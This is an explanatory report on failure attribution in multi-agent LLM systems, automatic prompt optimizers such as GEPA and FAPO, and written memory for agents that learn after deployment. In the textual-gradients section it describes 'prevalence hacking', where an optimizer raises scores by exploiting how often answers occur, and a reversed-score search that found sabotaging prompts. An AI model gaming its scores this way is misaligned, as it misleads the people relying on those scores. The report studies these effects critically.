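Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this problem a definition. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i makes at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps and let the later ones follow correctly. The mistake is decisive if this changes the outcome:

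Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0, otherwise 0

Suppose a support agent opens the wrong customer's account at step 3, misspells a name at step 5 and refunds the wrong person at step 8. Correcting step 3 would make the run succeed, and correcting step 8 might too, but correcting the spelling would not. When a run has more than one decisive mistake, the definition refers to the earliest.

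The Who&When dataset contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. Logs from the systems assembled by a program have at most 10 steps, while logs from Magentic-One, which was built by hand, have between 5 and 130. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the decisive mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step. These figures average over tests where GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task and tests where it wasn't. The table gives the percentages without the answer, since a deployed system seldom has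 it.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

All three methods were worse than random guessing at naming the step that caused the failure on the short logs, and they were almost never right on the longest ones. Their totals were more useful than their individual verdicts. Across the Magentic-One logs, every method attributed the most failures to the same agent as the experts did. A prompt revision should address recurring failures, so a rough count may be enough to choose which prompt to revise.

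Later methods do much better. AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned from 2,500 annotated failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *FALAT* (2026) beat it by following the dependencies between steps, and named the right step in 46 percent of the short logs and 29 percent of the long ones. Newer models reach similar levels with a plain prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The models found the right step in 43 to 52 percent of the short logs and 25 to 39 percent of the long ones. These percentages imply test sets of about 63 and 28 logs, which are too small to rank the five models reliably, but even the best model was wrong about half the time or more.

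Some of this accuracy may come from guessing well. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, on three other benchmarks, predictors that never compare one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. Some used only a step's position in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore subtracts the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the log's content, such as "always pick the last step". If that rule is right in 40 percent of the logs, a method that scores 50 percent has gained only 10 points from reading them.

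Zheng and colleagues got a more hopeful result by training simple classifiers on the internal states of seven small open models. The classifiers found the mistaken step in 37 to 48 percent of the short logs, whereas prompting the same models found it in at most 24 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. But the same doubt applies here, because the classifiers learned from labelled logs in the same benchmark and may partly have learned where in a log the mistakes tend to be.

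Another approach is to test a suspected cause directly. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) changes one step of a failed run at a time and measures how the change affects the outcome. This is closer to the definition than asking a model what caused the failure, but it requires a way to tell whether the changed run succeeded.

A developer could do the same with the instructions in the sorter's prompt by deleting one rule at a time and rerunning the failed messages. If "The payment page won't load" is sorted correctly without the rule about payments, that rule was the cause. The method would not explain the errors after the new refund policy, because a sentence missing from the prompt caused them.

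### The first prompt optimizers

Programs that rewrite prompts predate research on failure attribution, and most don't use it. APE (2022), the optimizer in Li and colleagues' tests across datasets, has a model propose instructions and keeps the best. OPRO (2023) also shows the model its earlier prompts and their scores. Neither gives the model an explanation of why a prompt failed. In ProTeGi (2023), a model describes the errors in words and then edits the prompt to address them. The description is called a "textual gradient", after the numerical gradients used to adjust a network's weights in training. TextGrad (2024) extends the analogy to systems with several model calls, passing criticism of the final answer back to each prompt. DSPy (2023) lets a developer define the steps of such a system in code and leave the prompts to an optimizer. One such optimizer, MIPRO, chooses the instructions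 and worked examples for all the steps together.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the optimizer that most work in 2026 uses as its standard of comparison. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined criticism in words with an evolutionary search. The developer provides a system with one or more prompts, labelled examples, a scoring function that can also return comments, and a budget of runs. A run means processing one example and scoring the result. GEPA then works as follows:

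1. Split the examples into a feedback set, which the model that rewrites the prompts may read, and a selection set, which only produces scores.
2. Score the starting prompts on every example in the selection set.
3. Pick a candidate from the pool of prompts found so far.
4. Pick one of its prompts to revise, taking them in rotation.
5. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set, and record the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and the comments.
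6. Give the current prompt and these records to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
7. Run the new version on the same batch and discard it unless the score improves.
8. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
9. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

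Suppose the sorter's current prompt, A, tells the model to answer "billing" whenever a message mentions a charge or a payment. The company has labelled some messages under the new refund policy, and GEPA draws three of them. With prompt A, the model correctly sorts "I was charged twice in May" as billing, but it wrongly sorts "The payment page won't load" and "Please refund me for Tuesday's outage" the same way. The comments explain that a broken page is a technical fault and that engineers now handle refunds for outages.

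From these records, the model writes prompt B: "Answer technical if something in the product does not work or the customer wants a refund for an outage. Answer billing for other questions about charges, invoices or refunds." B gets all three messages right, so GEPA scores it on the selection set. The table shows how B might compare with A and with C, a candidate from an earlier round, on a selection set of five messages. A real selection set would have far more.

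| Message | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My invoice has the wrong address" | right | right | right |
| "u took my money twice" | wrong | right | right |
| "Your payment page is blank" | wrong | right | wrong |
| "Refund me for last night's outage" | wrong | right | wrong |
| "The app crashed and now I've been charged twice" | right | wrong | wrong |

GEPA keeps every candidate that is among the best on at least one message, unless another candidate does at least as well on every message and better on some. These candidates form the Pareto set. A simple search would continue only from B, which has the best total. GEPA drops C because B does at least as well on every message. A's total is no better than C's, but GEPA keeps A because it alone gets the last message right. GEPA then picks the next parent at random, weighted by the number of messages on which each candidate is among the best.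 B is among the best on four messages and A on two, so A has a one-in-three chance of being picked. A later version of A might keep its rule about charges and add the exceptions from B.

GEPA's optional merge step combines two candidates that descend from the same ancestor and have improved different prompts. The support desk has only one prompt, so it has nothing to merge. If it also had a prompt for writing replies, GEPA could take the sorting prompt from one candidate and the reply prompt from the other.

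### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO had 24,000 runs for each task. The table gives the scores of Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's budget (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
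| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (obeying exact constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and GRPO gained 3.7. The paper's best-known claim, that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO, comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its final prompt after 678 runs. The search continued after that because nobody could know whether a better prompt would turn up. Measured by full budgets, GEPA still used between 3 and 13 times fewer runs than GRPO.

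The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead was largest, GEPA received comments naming the documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only the scores. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is the advantage of learning through language. The advantage is real, but somebody has to write a scoring function that produces useful comments.

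On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad and 58.7 for a newer version of MIPRO. Keeping a Pareto set seems to help. On four of the tasks, GEPA improved Qwen3 8B's average by 12.4 points, but by only 6.1 when it always revised the best candidate. Merging was less reliable, raising the average by about a point on GPT-4.1 mini and lowering it by more than two on Qwen3.

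GEPA has also helped a stronger model. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. Part of the gain came from rules about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which made answers that had almost matched the expected ones match them.

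GEPA can also fill a prompt with special cases if it is left to run. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied it to two successive sets of tasks for an agent. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The new text was organized as lessons about particular tasks, and some of those lessons hurt performance on other tasks. This is another case of prompt overfitting, and GEPA may encourage it by instructing the model to include every niche fact it can identify about the task.

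### Attributing failures before rewriting

GEPA revises a system's prompts in rotation, regardless of which one caused the failures. FAPO (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at Cisco, looks for the cause first. Its optimizer, Claude Code, runs the whole system on the training cases and saves the output of every step. Simple rules then assign each failure to a likely step by checking, for example, whether a search returned text related to the question, whether a step returned nothing, and whether the final answer was right but surrounded by extra words. A model examines the failures further, groups them, and judges whether a new prompt could fix them. Claude Code proposes one change for the largest group, and a second agent checks it for rule violations and leaked answers before the next test. FAPO changes the system's structure only if prompt edits stop helping and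 the analysis points to a structural fault.

FAPO scored higher than GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons across six benchmarks and three models, with an average lead of 14.1 points. But six of those wins came on HoVer and IFBench, where FAPO also changed the system's structure, while GEPA could only edit prompts. FAPO added search steps on HoVer and code that enforces the required constraints on IFBench. In the other 12 comparisons, FAPO's final versions also changed only prompts. It won nine of these and led by 4.3 points on average across the 12. GEPA led in all three AIME comparisons, but by no more than the variation between runs.

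These results don't show that attribution caused the lead, because Kassianik and colleagues did not test FAPO without attribution. They credit the advantage on prompts to Claude Code's longer reasoning. One run shows how attribution can help. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, FAPO sorted the failures into 13 answers that were right but too wordy, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. A rule to be brief raised accuracy on the validation questions from 39.2 to 65.7 percent, and a rule to always answer raised it to 70.3 percent. FAPO then reported that most of the remaining failures came from the search step, where better wording was unlikely to help.

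Other successors try to make the search more efficient. GEPA uses most of its runs to score candidates on the selection set, and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) aims to reduce this scoring. *AdaGEPA* (2026) adapts how the optimizer allocates its feedback.

### The dispute over textual gradients

In FAPO's HotpotQA run, two short rules about the form of an answer accounted for a 31-point gain. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that most gains from such methods are of this general kind. They reasoned that if written criticism worked like a gradient, an optimizer given wrong labels should learn the wrong thing.

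They tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. Some optimizers followed the gradient analogy, using one call to work out how the answer should change, a second to work out how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and a third to rewrite the prompt. Others asked for a better prompt in a single call. Each version ran with correct labels, with wrong labels, and with none. Some runs accepted every rewrite. Others used validation, generating three rewrites at a time and keeping the best only if it beat the current prompt on separate examples.

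The gradient-like methods improved on the starting prompt in all three tasks, but they beat the single call significantly only on the liar puzzles, and only without validation. Wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. Leaving the labels out reduced accuracy only on the liar puzzles. Even after 100 rewrites based on wrong labels, the model's answers had not moved toward those labels. Melcer and colleagues think that the optimizers mostly add general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping the answer short, and seldom learn much from particular questions.

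One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles succeeded because of a false statement. The correct answer in these puzzles is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer far too often. Feedback from an LLM judge wrongly stated that one puzzle had a definite solution, and the optimizer generalized this to all of them. The new prompt told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always have definite answers. Accuracy rose because most of the puzzles do have definite answers. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking. It would make a prompt fragile under label shift, a change in how often each answer is correct. If only 5 percent of the mail were technical, a rule to avoid that answer might raise the sorter's score, but the score would fall if a faulty update brought in many technical complaints.

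Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026), in *SPRIG*, provide some support for the idea that general advice accounts for much of the gain from prompt tuning. They tuned a single set of general instructions for 42 benchmarks at once, and it did nearly as well as prompts tuned separately for each benchmark with ProTeGi. Neither kind of tuning had much effect on larger models.

A defender of textual gradients could say that the experiments undermine the gradient metaphor more than the methods, which did raise accuracy. The evidence is also weakest for optimizers that use validation, as GEPA does. Melcer and colleagues ran each version with validation only five times because of the cost. They estimated that a single comparison between these versions had a 12 percent chance of detecting even a large effect, compared with 79 percent without validation. They used only one model and did not test evolutionary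 optimizers.

The wrong labels also contained little that a prompt could express. On the liar puzzles and the arithmetic, they were random, so there was no rule to learn. A new refund policy, by contrast, is a rule that a prompt can state in one sentence. FAPO learned such rules when it tuned a prompt for GPT-5 to classify software vulnerabilities. The best prompt listed labelling conventions, such as which of several similar categories to use for a buffer overflow, and raised test accuracy from 72.1 to 76.1 percent. Labels probably matter most in tasks like this, where the right answer depends on a convention that the model would not otherwise follow.

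### What people still supply

Each of these optimizers needs labelled examples, a way to score the results, and a person to start it. The number of examples can be small. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) gives GEPA 25 for training and 25 for validation, though with a set of 25, one lucky answer raises the score by four points. Agrawal and colleagues used 450 for HotpotQA, not counting the test set. FAPO also needs a written description of the task and a list of permitted changes.

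The optimizer searches for prompts that improve the score, so the choice of score determines what it finds. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA searched for instructions that made the model fail while still describing the task correctly. It found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the instructions. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model ended its replies with the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

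After the change in refund policy, outdated labels would distort an optimizer's scores just as they distort a regression test's results. If 6 of the 200 messages in GEPA's selection set are outage refunds still labelled "billing", a prompt that follows the new policy loses three percentage points, and more runs would only make the sorter better at applying the old policy.

New labels solve this, but the optimizer can still easily miss a rare case. If outage refunds make up 3 percent of the mail, a random batch of three messages contains one only about 9 percent of the time. Even a random sample of 100 messages has about a 5 percent chance of containing none. The company could improve the odds by labelling the messages that staff have moved between teams. FAPO may also help, since it groups failures from all the training cases and would put several misrouted refunds together.

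These programs therefore automate the developer's work of trying one wording after another, and they often find a better one. To adapt without help, the system would also have to detect that the task has changed and obtain examples of the new version. A monitor's alarm could start the optimizer but would not supply those examples.

### Generating the examples

A model can also write examples for the optimizer to use. In Yu, Yu and colleagues' *SIPDO* (2025), one model generates increasingly difficult test cases and another repairs the prompt:

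1. Choose a label at random, in the proportions expected in real data.
2. Using a few real examples as a guide, generate a new input with that label at the current level of difficulty.
3. Run the prompt on it. If the answer is wrong, have a model explain the error, suggest a change and rewrite the prompt.
4. Repeat until the prompt gets the new case right, then test it on all the earlier generated cases and repair any that now fail.
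5. Increase the difficulty and start again.

On six reasoning tasks, GPT-4o averaged 89.1 percent accuracy with SIPDO's prompts, 81.5 percent with a standard step-by-step prompt, and 89.2 percent with prompts from PromptAgent, an optimizer that uses real examples. On the three other models, SIPDO beat PromptAgent by 2 to 7 points. When SIPDO's generated examples did not get harder over time, GPT-4o's average fell to 73.7 percent, below that of the step-by-step prompt, so easy generated examples may be worse than none.

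The method still relies on people for real examples and an estimate of how common each label is, although Yu and colleagues describe it as working without external supervision. After each iteration, it also tests the prompt on real data and, if accuracy is too low, uses the wrong answers to revise it. The mathematical guarantee assumes that every generated label is correct. A program can check this for drawings of shapes by counting lines and arcs, but it can't check the sorter's labels this way.

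A generator working from the old refund policy would pass that policy on to the prompt, as Li and colleagues' machine-made labels would. With the memo about the new policy, it can produce hundreds of correctly labelled requests in minutes, including borderline ones that have not yet come up. But the system could then also add the memo's rule directly to the prompt and use the generated requests to check that the rule works.

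## Learning from each task after deployment

A prompt optimizer can test a new wording on the same labelled examples as often as its budget allows, but a deployed system handles each message once and usually has no tuning set. It can still learn without any change to the model's weights by writing notes on what happened and adding them to the prompts for later messages.

### How written memory works

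Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, describe most written memories as versions of one loop. Let M_t be the memory when task x_t arrives. The program then takes three steps:

1. Search: retrieve the relevant entries, R_t = R(M_t, x_t).
2. Synthesize: combine those entries with the task in a prompt, C_t = C(x_t, R_t), from which the model produces its answer ŷ_t.
3. Evolve: write a new entry m_t = h(x_t, ŷ_t, f_t), where f_t is any feedback on the answer, and update the memory, M_{t+1} = U(M_t, m_t).

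Suppose the sorter labels "Please refund me for Tuesday's outage" as billing and the staff move it to the engineers. The new entry might contain the message, the wrong label and the correction. When "Refund me for last night's outage" arrives, the program compares embeddings, finds that entry and adds it to the prompt, and the model labels the new message as technical.

Systems differ in what they record, how they condense it and how much they retrieve. An entry can be a full transcript or a one-sentence lesson. An update can add an entry, merge it with existing ones or rewrite the whole memory. Some systems put the entire memory in every prompt, while others retrieve only the closest matches.

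Wei and colleagues compared several memory designs. ExpRAG stores each past task with its answer and outcome, and retrieves the most similar ones. ReMem also lets the model delete and reorganize entries while it works. In four simulated environments, including household chores and science experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49 percent of tasks with a simple history of earlier work, 63 percent with ExpRAG and 78 percent with ReMem. On exam questions, mathematics and tool use, its average rose only from 54 percent without memory to 59 percent with ExpRAG and 58 percent with ReMem. In all these tests, the feedback was whether the answer was correct, which a support desk seldom learns for every message.

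### Agentic Context Engineering

As notes accumulate, a program has to condense them. A system called Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite its whole memory after each task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it achieved with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

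Their own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It keeps a playbook, which is a list of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and counters for how often it was helpful or harmful. For each task, ACE works as follows:

1. The generator attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt, and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
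2. The reflector reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, and draws lessons from what went right or wrong. It can refine these lessons over several rounds.
3. The curator turns the lessons into a small set of additions to the playbook.
4. Ordinary code, with no model involved, adds the new entries and updates the existing ones.
5. After each update, or only when the playbook gets too long, the program compares the entries' embeddings and removes near-duplicates.

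The same model can fill all three roles with different prompts. The model never rewrites the whole list, so one bad summary cannot erase it. On AppWorld's normal test set, ACE raised DeepSeek V3.1's average score from 53.3 to 70.3. When Zhang and colleagues removed the small additive edits, the score rose only to 56.9, so most of the gain depended on how ACE stored its lessons.

### What ACE learned without the correct answers

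Zhang and colleagues tested ACE in two settings. Offline, it built a playbook by going through training tasks up to five times. The playbook then stayed fixed. Online, it went through the test tasks once, updating the playbook after each answer. The table shows DeepSeek V3.1's scores when the reflector did or did not receive the correct answers. The AppWorld score combines the share of tasks completed with the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every task. In Formula, the model does financial calculations, and in FiNER, it assigns one of 139 labels to items in financial reports.

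| Test | No playbook | Offline, with answers | Offline, without answers | Online, with answers | Online, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | not reported | 56.1 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 |

The agent that scored 56.1 on AppWorld started with an empty playbook. The paper's main online result, 59.5, came from an agent whose initial playbook was built from the training tasks. A system without a tuning set would not have that playbook.

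Withholding the answers made little difference on AppWorld because the agent could still see whether its code ran or failed. On Formula, the model could probably recheck its own calculations. FiNER offered no comparable feedback, and online learning without answers lowered accuracy there by 3.4 points. The sorter's task is more like FiNER than AppWorld because the sorter picks a label from a fixed list and nothing visibly fails when the label is wrong.

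The loss on FiNER did not occur with every model. Under the same conditions, ACE gained 1.7 points with GPT-5.1, 3.9 with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.1 with Llama 3.3 70B. So even without feedback, a playbook can help a little, perhaps by making the model's approach more consistent. Dynamic Cheatsheet, however, lost accuracy with all four models, by up to 10.8 points.

ACE also tolerated some bad lessons. Zhang and colleagues replaced its normal reflector with a deliberately harmful one at regular intervals. Accuracy on FiNER was still 76.1 percent when they did this at every fifth step, but fell to 66.7 percent when they did it at every step. This is reassuring about occasional mistakes, but less relevant to a policy change, after which the same outdated lesson would be wrong every time it applied.

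### When a failed score teaches the wrong lesson

ACE's reflector and curator do not get better at writing lessons, because their instructions stay the same. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) tested whether they could improve. Hu gave the part of the system that updates the playbook its own memory, which persisted across tasks. One version started with a memory built by retrying tasks offline. The agent itself attempted each task only once.

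Neither version reliably beat the corresponding ACE-style system on AppWorld, a benchmark that should have favored gains because its tasks are related and repeatedly use the same apps. In an experiment with a smaller model, the version with the extra memory produced a much larger playbook and did worse. Hu suggests that letting a prompt grow without curation may hurt performance.

Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools and tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents that did not adapt. The experiment could not show why, so Hu built an automated workflow to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed, using the benchmark's internal files and records of the attempts. The workflow reported a problem with the benchmark in all 74 cases, but an agent fault supported by the evidence in only 35. In the other 39, a reflector would have had no established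 agent mistake to learn from.

Hu chose tasks with many failures, so the audit does not estimate how common faults are across Toolathlon. An agent may also have failed a faulty task for some other reason. But the audit gives a plausible reason ACE might not help on Toolathlon, since a failed score does not show whether the agent, the task or the scoring was at fault.

At the support desk, an automatic check with outdated labels could have the same effect if it led the reflector to write a lesson that sends refund requests for outages to billing. If the check is wrong on 5 percent of messages and the sorter is right on 90 percent, then out of every 100 messages the check rejects 4.5 correct answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so about a third of the failures would be misleading. If the sorter were right on 98 percent, the check would reject 4.9 correct answers and only 1.9 wrong ones, and over 70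 percent of the failures would be misleading. Learning from failures therefore requires more accurate scoring as a system gets better.

A real failure can also lead to a lesson that is too broad. In a game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent tried one combination of gems and failed. The program that revised its prompt then added a rule against testing combinations the agent had never tried. An agent that follows such a rule can't discover that the rule is wrong. In the same benchmark, Kimi K3 did best overall with a memory that kept full histories of play instead of condensing them into rules.

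### Streams of mixed tasks

Most early tests of written memory used one kind of task at a time. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including AppWorld, software repair and expert questions. It arranged them in three ways: with a separate memory for each benchmark, with one memory carried from benchmark to benchmark, and with all the tasks shuffled together. The agents received no correct answers and had to rely on execution results and their own assessments.

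GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8 percent without memory. With ACE, it averaged 47.1 percent when each benchmark had its own playbook, 44.5 percent when the benchmarks came one after another, and 42.4 percent when the tasks were shuffled. On AppWorld, where ACE had helped DeepSeek a lot, it lowered GPT-5.4's score in all three arrangements, from 44.6 percent to between 32.9 and 39.1 percent. A stream with only 50 AppWorld tasks gives a model few chances to apply its lessons, and a stronger model may have less to learn from them. But Yan and colleagues found no simple relation between a model's strength and how much it gained from learning. The weakest of their three models got worse, and the middle one improved more than the strongest.

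ACE did better with separate playbooks, while methods that retrieve a few matching entries tended to do better on the shuffled stream. This is probably because a shared playbook fills with advice about other tasks. However, the best retrieval result for GPT-5.4 is not very reliable. A memory method called A-Mem raised the model's average on the shuffled stream to 50.4 percent, but almost all of the gain came from Tau2, a test of customer service conversations whose scores varied widely between runs. Without Tau2, the average was 45.3 percent with A-Mem and 44.9 percent with no memory.

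A system's average gain from learning after deployment can depend on a single domain. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compares systems that keep learning with frozen versions of the same systems. One learning system led its frozen version by 3.46 points overall, but trailed it by 1.68 points when the benchmark's designers left out one domain. Another system did better with learning in 15 of 24 streams, but if learning made no difference, a result at least that good would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

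### When the tasks change midway

Lessons can also become less useful as tasks change. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) replayed two streams of tasks to compare a system that stopped learning partway through with one that continued. The frozen system tended to fall further behind the more the new tasks differed from those before the stop (a correlation of −0.53). Continued learning therefore helps when tasks change, at least compared with keeping old lessons unchanged. It is harder to show that a system revises lessons that have become wrong.

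Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built changes into some of their six tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and earns more reward the fewer queries it uses. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from ability, they run each system with and without its accumulated experience and compute

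gain = (reward with experience − reward without it) / (maximum reward − reward without it)

A system that scores 0.55 out of 1 with experience and 0.40 without it has a gain of 25 percent. The table shows GPT-5.4's average gain with different kinds of memory across the six tasks.

| Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 (extracts and retrieves facts) | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
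| ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Keeping the full history beat ACE and the notepad, but on this measure Mem0 did just as well. Asawa and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the full history beats dedicated memory systems. The full history also has an advantage in these tests because the streams contain only tens of tasks. A support desk that handles thousands of messages a week could not put them all in one prompt.

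Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first task after each change, when a system can rely only on earlier lessons. The gain was close to zero for ACE and for GPT-5.4 with the full history, so earlier lessons neither helped nor hurt them much. In other cases, the researchers often saw agents keep using early, incorrect conclusions even after feedback showed that the resulting answers were wrong.

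In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how one set of lessons interferes with another. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash four streams of tasks in which the topic, the workflow or the whole environment changed without notice, and told it after each training task whether it had succeeded. They tested three methods: GEPA, which rewrites one shared prompt; ReasoningBank, which retrieves the single most similar entry from a memory; and Meta-Harness, which can also edit the code around the model. At the end of the streams, GEPA was 3.7 points above the starting system on average, ReasoningBank 2.5 points and Meta-Harness 1.4 points.

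Some large losses don't show up in the averages. In one stream, the first 50 requests to a set of tools lacked necessary details, so the agent had to ask the user for them. The next 50 requests were complete, and asking was a mistake. GEPA raised accuracy on incomplete requests by 15.5 points after the first block. Only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second, because GEPA had replaced the instruction to ask with an instruction to act at once. The share of incomplete requests on which the agent asked for details fell from 29.8 to 11.2 percent.

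That stream contains what this report calls an input shift. The right response to an incomplete request never changed, and one instruction could have covered both cases: ask if something is missing, and otherwise act. GEPA discarded a lesson that was still valid because the recent examples didn't require it.

ReasoningBank kept its old entries but often retrieved the wrong ones. Incomplete and complete requests were worded so similarly that an incomplete request was, on average, as close to the nearest complete request as to the nearest other incomplete one. By the end of the stream, ReasoningBank retrieved an entry about complete requests for 52 percent of the incomplete ones, and the gain on incomplete requests had fallen from 12.5 to 4.5 points. Similarity search would have the same problem after the new refund policy, since old and new entries about outage refunds would contain nearly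 the same words.

Lessons from earlier tasks also hurt performance on a later kind of task before GEPA had begun learning from it. After two blocks of database questions, GEPA's prompt instructed the agent to explore and verify before answering. This lowered accuracy on incomplete tool requests by 6.8 points, because the agent called tools to look for the missing details instead of asking for them. When GEPA then learned about tool requests, it condensed seven sections on databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and a four-point gain on one of the databases disappeared by the end of the stream. This resembles the context collapse that ACE was designed to prevent, but Chen and colleagues did not test ACE.

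### Whether systems discard stale lessons

The refund policy is a concept shift, so the old lesson is wrong. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) test this case with simulated trading. An agent goes through three episodes in which one market relation holds, then two in which the relation has changed. Before and after each of the last two episodes, they test a frozen copy of the agent's memory on a separate episode with the new relation. They subtract any change in a system without memory from the agent's change, so a positive result means that the agent revised its rule.

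None of the nine methods showed a statistically significant revision. The highest average after two episodes came from a memory that writes a rule from every episode, although its rules did worse than no memory on ordinary new tasks. A memory that activates a rule only after several episodes support it had a negative average. We might expect this trade-off, since waiting for confirmation protects against flukes but delays the response to a real change. But the differences could be due to chance, and the agents had only six decisions, three per episode, from which to discover that the rule had changed. The test doesn't rule out that the methods could revise reliably with more evidence.

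Outdated notes are hard to detect even when the new information is available. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents models with 400 scenarios in which later evidence invalidates something an agent has stored about a user. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old information was still true. They also struggled when a change in one fact invalidated related notes. For example, a sorter might replace its note on refunds for outages but keep another that tells customers to contact billing about those refunds.

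An updated note doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one system retrieved the latest correct value in 55 difficult episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) cites evidence that agents can also make the opposite error, following recalled experience too closely and passing on stale lessons.

ACE has only a limited way to remove outdated entries. Its counters can identify an entry that keeps causing errors only if the generator marks it as harmful, which is unlikely when nothing reveals the error. Even with feedback, if the program compared the totals, an entry that was helpful 200 times before the policy change would still have a good record long afterwards. The step that removes duplicates might also merge "billing handles refunds for outages" with "engineers handle refunds for outages",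 since their wording is nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues list contradiction checks and regular pruning of outdated entries as possible additions to ACE, and suggest that experts could identify outdated information for removal.

Keeping a record of changes may work better than deleting old notes. *EvoArena* (2026) tests agents in environments that change repeatedly, and finds that they do much worse on chains of changes than on single steps. Its memory, EvoMem, stores the history of updates for agents to retrieve as evidence, which improved results when software, validation rules or user preferences changed. For the sorter, an entry could record that billing handled refunds for outages until Friday and that engineers have handled them since. The date would show which of two similar entries applies.

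### Where written memory is most likely to help

A lesson from one task can help more with the next when the tasks are similar. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem's gains were larger on datasets whose tasks were more alike, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the agent has to be able to recognize the similarity. *Learn2Play Bench* found that changing a game's layout or characters could slow learning even when the rules stayed the same.

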